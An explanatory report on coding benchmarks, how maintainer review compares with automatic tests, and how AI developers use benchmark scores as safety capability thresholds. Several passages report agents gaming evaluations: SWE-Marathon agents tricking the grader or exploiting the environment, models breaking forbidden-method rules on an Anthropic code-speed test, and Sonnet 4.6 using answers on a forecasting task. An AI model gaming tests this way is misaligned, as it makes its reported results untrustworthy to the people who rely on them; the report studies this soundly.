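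It also varied by project: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference could reflect the reviewer's strictness as much as the project's standards.

METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which it succeeds half the time:

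| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The values are rough because Verified has few very short or very long tasks to fit a curve to, but METR considers the large difference between the two columns its most robust finding from this analysis. Any estimate of how long an agent can work alone that is based on SWE-bench will depend heavily on who does the grading.

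### Why did the maintainers reject them?

Reviewers could reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example if it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests in many cases where earlier models had failed them, but those patches still fell short on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

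Later audits of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE also found accepted patches that didn't fix the issue, and better tests could catch these. Complaints about quality are partly a matter of taste, since reviewers rejected some gold patches too. To reduce the effect of taste, METR also counted a patch as good enough if the reviewer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their automatic scores, so minor objections can't be the main explanation for the gap.

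METR's most important caveat is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. A human developer whose pull request is rejected usually reads the comments and fixes the code, and an agent might do the same in minutes. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems.

This caveat matters less when judging autonomy than when judging ability, because an agent that needs a maintainer to point out that its fix is incomplete still depends on someone to check its patch.

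### Does the gap remain with newer models?

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The models that now solve over 95% of Verified may write much better code, and the trend in METR's data is too uncertain to extend to them. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

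*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a LessWrong post, goes further, arguing from the same data that LLMs' programming ability had not improved for over a year. Five models are too few for that conclusion. A reply to the post objects that METR mixed flagship and smaller models and missed a noticeable improvement around Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The post acknowledges that there may have been such an improvement, but notes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Sonnet 4.5.

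FrontierCode tests newer models against maintainers' standards, though without a blind review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers wrote for 36 projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task and specified what would stop them from merging a solution. These *blockers* can concern behaviour, speed, or changes to code that the task doesn't involve. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. The others score between 0 and 100% based on the full list of criteria, which includes style and readability.

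The grading addresses some weaknesses of SWE-Bench Pro. If a correct solution uses a different function name, a language model can adapt the tests to it. The agent must also write its own tests, which must fail on the old code to show that they detect the problem.

In one FrontierCode task, a program prints warnings from many places, and the agent has to create a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 used it only for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The patch would pass the kind of tests SWE-bench uses, but FrontierCode rejects it. Some maintainers would probably have accepted it with a comment.

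In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the 100 hardest in a revised version, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero and no solution scores more than 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 54.6% of its attempts.

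That is far below its 89.9% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the tasks differ, so stricter review can't explain the whole gap. Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, sells a coding agent called Devin and checked the benchmark's accuracy itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, publishes a "tasteful solve" rate for its own benchmark. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had a tasteful solve on 33 tasks, which put their rates more than four points above Opus 4.8's 30.5%. Thirteen tasks were solved by all three models, and 55 were solved by at least one. Each model therefore failed many tasks that another one solved.

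### Requirements that reviewers add

Some of what code reviewers ask for can be tested automatically. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to collect such requests from real code reviews, such as a requirement that a change not break programs written for the old version. It leaves out requests about naming and formatting, which are hard to test.

An AI agent then planted a bug in a suitable project and wrote two sets of tests. One checks whether a patch fixes the bug and the other checks the reviewer's requirement. The agent also had to write a patch that passes only the first set and another that passes both. This shows that a patch can fix the bug without meeting the requirement, and that it's possible to do both. People inspected all 303 finished tasks, which cover 75 Python projects.

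In a task about saving a table of data, the program accepts a type of number that the file format can't store, when it should report an error. The reviewer requires the error message to name the unsupported type, such as `complex128`. A patch that only reports "unsupported type" fixes the bug but fails this requirement.

| Model | Fixes the bug | Also meets the requirement | Meets both if not told the requirement |
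|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 52.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 42.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 39.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

In the first two columns of results, the models were given the requirement, yet 221 of the 644 patches that fixed the bug (34%) failed to meet it. METR's reviewers, by contrast, could reject a patch for breaking an unwritten rule. Models did worst when a requirement went beyond the reported case, for instance when a fix had to cover related situations or release files and memory properly.

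Telling GPT-5.5 the requirement raised its score by 11.5 points, so projects can avoid some rejections by writing their rules down. The extra instruction also helped the other three models overall, but it lowered the share of bugs they fixed by 3.3 to 9.9 points.

SWE-Gate may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Its requirement tests could reject a valid solution that He and colleagues didn't think of, as happened in SWE-bench. Each model also had only one attempt per task, and GPT-5.5 was no longer the strongest model by October 2026.

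### What do issue-based tests leave out?

Even a perfect grader would cover only part of an engineer's job, because SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro start from a change that somebody has already chosen and completed. Several kinds of work are missing:

- Somebody else has decided what to build, so the system never has to judge whether a feature is worth adding.
- The request is clear enough to test, often because people selected or rewrote it.
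- Nobody reviews the patch, so the system doesn't have to explain its choices or respond to criticism.
- Nobody has to maintain the code afterwards.
- The task ends after one change, while a real project can involve hundreds that depend on one another.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that SWE-bench selects for tractable work, since every task comes from a clearly written issue with a cleanly merged fix. Developers also ask agents to upgrade dependencies or choose an architecture, and these tasks rarely have one right answer. Gorinova and colleagues argue that benchmarks should test properties that many good solutions share, such as reuse of existing code.

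Even when agents fix a bug, a person can spend considerable time reviewing the fix. In *CHIA* (2026), agents tried to fix seven reported bugs in CIRCT, an open-source toolkit for designing computer chips. Two of the bugs no longer existed, and the agents fixed the other five. A graduate student with little experience of CIRCT then spent about an hour per issue making sure the changes were good enough to submit. That may still be much faster than fixing the bugs by hand, and the researchers also used agents to address the maintainers' comments.

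### Does agents' code cause trouble later?

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) gave models a task that built on either an agent's or a human's solution to an earlier task. Across four benchmarks and four leading models, building on agent code lowered the success rate more often than building on human code. The usual measures of code complexity didn't explain this well. The clearest warning sign was that the agent's code behaved slightly differently from the human version.

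A small difference in behaviour isn't always a defect. If the second task's tests came from the original developers, passing them may depend on matching the developers' choices. Some of the penalty could then come from another kind of unfair test.

Field data looks better for the agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. No agent's code was later edited measurably more per changed line than human code.

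However, people had chosen these tasks and already accepted the results, so the comparison excluded the worst agent code. Dividing by the number of changed lines also favours long patches, so an agent that writes twice as much code as necessary would look good. Claude Code looked only negligibly better than humans on the number of later changes, but much better per line, which suggests that its patches were larger. This illustrates a phrase in the full title of *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), "measurement choices decide the verdict".

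### How do agents do on long projects?

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) requires an agent to keep working on its own code. Each of the 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, and each request would take an engineer several hours. An agent might build a component, extend it and then make it faster, so a poor early decision causes problems later. The best of nine leading models solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 chains were not solved by any model.

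The low score is compatible with fairly good work on each step. If a chain of ten steps counts only when all of them succeed, an agent that succeeds at each step 85% of the time completes 20% of the chains, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes 90%. A benchmark of single tasks would show only a modest gain, from 85% to 99%, and so would greatly understate the value of high reliability.

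*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 very long tasks, with an average of 27.2 million tokens used per attempt. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, solved 26%, according to ZenML. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to trick the grader or exploit the test environment instead of doing the work as intended. An engineer who delegates a day's work to an agent would have to check for this as well as for honest mistakes.

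These scores are as poor a basis for forecasts as SWE-Bench Pro's 23% was. Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models, and FrontierSWE has already needed a harder second version. That version, released in September 2026, has 34 tasks, such as rebuilding git in another programming language or training a weather-forecasting model, and allows 20 hours for each (Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*).

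### What happens in real projects?

Acceptance rates in real projects are lower than benchmark scores. Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis of 456,000 pull requests by agents, in which projects accepted 35% to 64%. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) reports that developers merged 238 of 387 changes (61.4%) to build files, which control how a program is put together. They merged most of these unmodified as soon as the automatic checks passed.

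A rejection doesn't always mean that the code was bad. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found projects that closed pull requests because they broke a rule about AI, because a maintainer objected to AI on principle, or because the code "looks AI to me". In most cases the maintainers gave no reason. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed the automatic checks. For changes that reorganise code, 146 reviewers were less willing when the code came from an AI and 21 were more willing. METR reduced this bias by hiding who had written each patch, although reviewers might still have guessed.

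A merge also doesn't prove that the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents claimed made a program faster. Only 18 did, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the patch's own tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show an improvement.

The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of how much finished software people get. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A 30% increase in releases is still large, but releases should have risen much more if writing code had been the only thing holding projects back.

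METR had found an even less favourable result in early 2025. Open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, even though the best models of the time already solved 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Those models are now old, so the result is mainly a warning about inferring usefulness from scores.

### How strong are the optimists' and sceptics' cases?

Optimists can argue that much of the remaining gap comes from how people use the models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% with one scaffold and 79.8% with another on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, according to figures collected by Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl. They also built a system in which some agents divide up a request, others write the code, and others review it. If agents can do the reviewing, METR's finding about first attempts may be a poor guide to what such a system would finally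 submit.

Practical work has also produced impressive results. One engineer supervised the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on real tasks with Rails, a framework for building websites, at a total cost of $75.

The Bun port shows that the long-project benchmarks don't set an upper limit on what agents can do with some supervision. But a port starts with a complete working program, so nobody has to decide what the software should do, and anyone can compare the new version with the old. Like the issues in SWE-bench, the project is unusually well specified. The Rails tasks took a median of 5.4 minutes per run, so they are evidence about small jobs.

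Landgrebe and Smith make the most sweeping sceptical argument. A model that does well on data like its training data is not guaranteed to do well on different data, and they argue that the real world always produces different data. The premise is sound, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a model will fail. Models have solved about half of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's private set, which few models can have seen.

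A better argument for scepticism is that agents still need a lot of human help. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI has strong reasons and ample resources to make its agents work alone. A benchmark that records only whether the final result passed would count these assisted tasks the same as tasks the agent finished by itself.

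Landgrebe and Smith concede in a footnote that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people carefully review the output. Most optimists would agree, but the two sides differ over whether agents can take over the reviewing too. Neither SWE-bench nor SWE-Bench Pro tests whether an agent can tell when its own work, or another agent's, is not good enough to merge.

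## What goes wrong when a benchmark score is read as a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for more safeguards. Nobody can observe ability directly, so companies have used benchmark scores instead. But a score also depends on the spending limit, the scaffold and the quality of the tests, and changing any of these can move a model across a pass mark.

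A model can miss a pass mark by less than one task. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved an average of 21.7 of the 45 longest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic had set the pass mark at 22.5.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic used SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly to measure more accurately whether models could complete software engineering tasks alone. That ability was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. Verified was one of several tests for that level, and OpenAI warned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of "Medium" autonomy. The announcement of Verified set no pass mark.

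Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's abilities to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards. In 2025 the policy included a checkpoint below its main autonomy thresholds, defined as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 standard for protecting models from theft by the time a model reached it.

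To test for this, Anthropic used the tasks in Verified that OpenAI's reviewers had expected to take more than an hour. A model would pass if it solved more than half of them, averaged over ten runs. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports an early result (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists the same test, and later cards kept it:

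| Model | Released | Average solved | Share | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 9.65 of 42 | 23% | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 37% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 40% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 47% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48% | 22.5 |

The tasks don't match the checkpoint very well. Reviewers expected only three of the 45 to take more than four hours. But their estimates were for an experienced engineer, while Anthropic's two to eight hours are for an entry-level one. All 45 tasks also come from the same 12 public Python projects, which is not a wide range.

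Sonnet 4.6's near miss had little practical effect because Anthropic had already put in place the safeguards for a higher threshold, the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had reached that threshold and described it as being in "a gray zone".

Anthropic also changed its policy that month. The new version puts less weight on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall risk assessment, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card. The policy now defines the danger as systems that fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI. For AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of speed. In May, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.8 did not fit the description, mainly because it was less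 capable than Mythos Preview.

The old pass mark would soon have stopped being useful. In Vals AI's later test, Claude Opus 5 solved 90% of the 42 tasks rated as taking one to four hours.

OpenAI also revised its framework in April 2025, adding a category for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. No coding benchmark measures this effect directly, but coding scores matter as evidence. In its July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release.

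### Early warning, ruling out and proof

A company can use a pass mark to get an early warning of a capability, to rule it out, or to prove that a model has it. A test that works for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

An early warning is a score that prompts the developer to start preparing. The score has to rise well before the danger arrives, but it doesn't need to be very accurate, because a false alarm only means preparing too soon. Anthropic describes one of its biology tests, on designing genetic sequences, as "an early indicator, necessary but insufficient". Timing is the main difficulty. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a company that needed a year to build its safeguards would have had to start before the first scores came out.

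Ruling out a dangerous capability takes a stricter test, one that any model with the capability would pass. Failing it shows that a model lacks the capability only if the tasks are a necessary part of the dangerous work, or easier than it, and the developer has got the best performance out of the model. Anthropic designed its autonomy tests for this purpose, arguing that a model that failed most of them probably couldn't greatly accelerate AI research, but that a high score would not be direct evidence that it could. Some of the 45 tasks are shorter than two hours, which matters little here because a model that can't do those is unlikely to manage longer ones.

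A passing score proves that a model has an ability only if a model without it would be very unlikely to pass. For that to hold, the tasks must cover the whole range of relevant work, the solutions must be new to the model, and the tests must catch incomplete answers. Neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-Bench Pro meets these conditions, so even a score of 97% doesn't prove that a model can do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour tasks.

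A test can have one threshold for ruling a capability out and a higher one for ruling it in. On a set of virology tasks, Anthropic set these at 50% and 80% for the ASL-3 capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, between the two, so Anthropic had to rely on other evidence. A single threshold at 65% would have ruled the capability in on the same weak evidence.

How much a low score establishes depends on how many dangerous models also score low. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. Six of them fail a test because its scaffold is poor, and 72 of the other 80 correctly fail. A model that fails has a 6 in 78 chance of being dangerous, or about 8%. That is lower than the original 20%, but probably too high to rule out a severe risk. If only one dangerous model fails with a better scaffold, the chance falls to 1 in 73, or 1.4%.

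### What puts a model on the wrong side?

| | Score below the mark | Score above the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | Missed capability. Causes: tests that reject correct work, tight budgets, weak scaffolds | Correct result |
| The model lacks the capability | Correct result | False alarm. Causes: memory of the answers, retrieval during the test, tests that accept incomplete work |

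Several of these errors can affect the same score. If Anthropic's 45 tasks had serious faults at the 16.4% rate found in OpenAI's February 2026 audit, about seven would be flawed. If those seven are impossible to pass, Sonnet 4.6 solved 21.7 of the other 38, or 57%, which is above the threshold. But if it passed two of the 45 only because it remembered the fixes, its score without those two passes would be 19.7 of 45, or 44%.

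Even if every task were fair, a score on only 45 tasks could be off by about 15 points either way, no matter how many times Anthropic repeats them.

Trying to avoid underestimating a model can lead evaluators to overestimate it. In one Anthropic test, a model has to make a piece of code run faster, and the scaffold repeatedly prompts it to consider whether it could do more. Some versions of the task forbid certain methods. Anthropic found that these prompts often led recent models to break the rules, and the grader didn't detect it. The scores then measured a mixture of skill and willingness to ignore instructions, so Anthropic stopped treating those versions as reliable.

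Reading the transcripts can catch such cases. Sonnet 4.6 twice beat the pass mark on a forecasting task, but the transcripts showed that it had used the answers to train or select its forecasting model. Anthropic threw out both results.

Saturation is a different problem, because a threshold that models already exceed can no longer help rule a capability out. Anthropic had a second test for its checkpoint, in which a model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. The threshold was a good result in 20% of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a good result in 4 of 30 attempts (13%), which counted towards ruling the capability out. Three months later, Opus 4 reached 33% and Sonnet 4 reached 28%. Anthropic declared the test saturated and stopped using it to rule anything out.

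### One model on both sides of a 30% mark

Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public set. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% when Scale AI limited it to $2 and 50 turns per task, so the company could release it without the safeguards. With no cost cap and up to 250 turns, the same model scored 42.7%, so the policy would require them.

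The higher score is the relevant one for this policy. With a limit of $2 per task, running all 731 tasks costs at most $1,462. Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to keep to the $2 limit, and could easily spend $20 or $200 on a single task that matters to them.

The company could write the conditions into the rule, for example "30% with no cost cap and 250 turns". That would prevent arguments about which run counts, but the rule would still go out of date as scaffolds improve. A policy that restricts a model therefore has to account for what other people could build around the model. OpenAI's approach in 2024 was to repeat its tests before, during and after training, as often as necessary to detect a significant change.

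Anthropic has run into the same problem on its code-speed test. It estimates that a person would need about eight hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190 times with the standard scaffold, just below the eight-hour threshold, according to a third-party summary titled *Claude Opus 4.6*. The LessWrong post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that it reached 427 times with an experimental scaffold, which is above the 40-hour threshold.

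### Is a lower score the cautious reading?

For safety, missing a dangerous capability is usually worse than raising a false alarm, because the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. If the weights are public, nobody can recall them. False alarms cost money and delay useful products, and a company that keeps raising them may start to explain away real warnings.

Many corrections lower benchmark scores. Researchers may remove tasks that a model could have memorised, or count only the patches that a maintainer would merge. The second correction roughly halved the scores in METR's study. Such corrections are sensible for a company deciding whether an AI system can replace an engineer, because the main risk is overestimating the system. But when a company is trying to show that a model is not dangerous, the same corrections can understate what the model can do and make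 the company's case look stronger than it is.

Each correction to a score needs a reason tied to the danger being assessed. Maintainers reject patches for untidy code, but an attacker wouldn't care as long as the program works. Blocking web access lets a researcher test whether a model can solve a new problem, but a misused model will often have web access. Removing memorised tasks is easier to justify if the danger involves original work, such as AI research, because remembering an old Django fix is little help there.

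A developer can calculate a high and a low estimate of a model's score. The highest credible estimate should be below the threshold to rule a capability out, and the lowest should be above it to show that the capability is present. Sonnet 4.6's estimates on the hard subset are 44% and 57%, which are on opposite sides of a 50% threshold, so they support neither conclusion.

### Scores as milestones in forecasts

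Forecasters also use scores as milestones. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The top score in August was 74.9%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so models passed 85% well under a year after the predicted date.

The miss in 2025 is some evidence that progress was slower than the scenario assumed, but it isn't very strong. OpenAI found so many flawed tasks in Verified that a model that did reach 85% might have got its last few points from memorized solutions. A ten-point gap near the top of the scale is also a poor measure of how far away automated AI research is, which was the scenario's main subject.

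Converting scores into other units can make them look more informative than they are. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* used the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 (80.8%) and Mythos Preview (93.9%) to estimate their time horizons, the length of task each model completes half the time. The estimates were 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. At an 80% success rate, they were 1.9 hours and 11 hours.

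The reader distrusted these numbers because nobody knew at what score on Verified only faulty tasks would remain unsolved. The reader estimated task lengths from when developers saved their code, but Verified has very few long tasks, so an estimate of 34 hours depends heavily on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks, so a few unfair tests or memorised fixes could change the result considerably.

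Anyone can check a forecast such as "85% by mid-2025", but it would be more useful if it also specified the scaffold, the budget, and what the forecasters would conclude about real work if it came true.

### Why use pass marks at all?

Pass marks are easy to apply, and anyone can check the result if the benchmark is public. Anthropic's test, for example, needs only 450 attempts at tasks that outsiders can run. A mark set in advance is also harder to dismiss than a general impression, especially for a company that wants to release its model.

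Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of research tasks where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It also passed most of the thresholds in another set. Anthropic still concluded that the model lacked this ability, but had to acknowledge that the benchmarks no longer clearly supported that conclusion. Without the thresholds, it could have described the same results simply as steady progress.

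Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that Anthropic should have gone further. He says that if a model aces every test for a capability, the developer should either presume the model has it or have used better tests. He accepts that barely passing may leave room for doubt, but objects to setting thresholds and then proceeding "on the basis of vibes".

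Anthropic's position is logically consistent, because passing a test designed to rule out a capability doesn't prove that a model has it. But if passing never has consequences, the test can only be used to reassure, and the company can keep replacing it with something more subjective. Mowshowitz's rule avoids this by making the company decide beforehand what to do when its tests can no longer rule the capability out. The company could apply the safeguards by default, as Anthropic in effect did for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

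### What do companies use instead?

As models passed its tests, Anthropic relied more on the judgment of its own staff. Eighteen employees, most of them among the heaviest users of Claude Code, each spent over two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own work. Nine said it at least doubled their productivity, and two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. None of the eighteen thought it had crossed the threshold.

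A survey can cover things that SWE-bench leaves out, such as whether a model understands the purpose of a project, but it is much easier to bias. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the 16-person survey for Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had to say how likely it was that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

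Five participants initially gave a higher answer. When Anthropic contacted them, four revised or clarified their views, and the fifth never directly answered the question. METR points out that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that the survey's title and wording may have encouraged low answers. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, reports that estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, which suggests that the participants were not judging the model in the same way.

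METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is not available before a release. METR's review was also not fully independent, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic requested no redactions.

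METR also objected to the threshold. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without being fully automated. A sustained doubling of research speed would cover that case, but it's hard to measure. One approach is to look for a faster rise in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which no single faulty test can distort much.

*Overview*, another summary of the card, reports that the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before for Mythos Preview, depending on the date chosen as the start of the acceleration. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers and concluded, with less confidence than for earlier models, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. The index measures what models can do, not how fast research is progressing, so the two rates need not match. But if a company set its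 threshold at a doubling of the index's growth rate, the choice of starting date would decide the result, much as the spending limit did for Sonnet 4.

Comparing a new model with an older one takes less work than assessing it in full, and is reasonable when the older one is clearly more capable, as Mythos Preview was relative to Opus 4.8. The conclusion is then only as reliable as the assessment of the older model. If each model is judged acceptable because it's only slightly better than the last, a series of small steps can cross a threshold without anyone noticing. Anthropic has warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in connection with one of its biology tests.

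Private tests with human results for comparison avoid some of these problems. For the genetic sequence test, Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished data and the results of 57 people from the leading edge of the field. Opus 4.8 did better than 90% of them at predicting how sequences would behave, but fell short of the 75th-percentile mark for designing new ones. A score like that is easier to interpret than a percentage of GitHub issues solved, and the model can't have memorised the answers. But the participants had only two to three hours, so the test can't show whether a model could carry out a research project that takes months.
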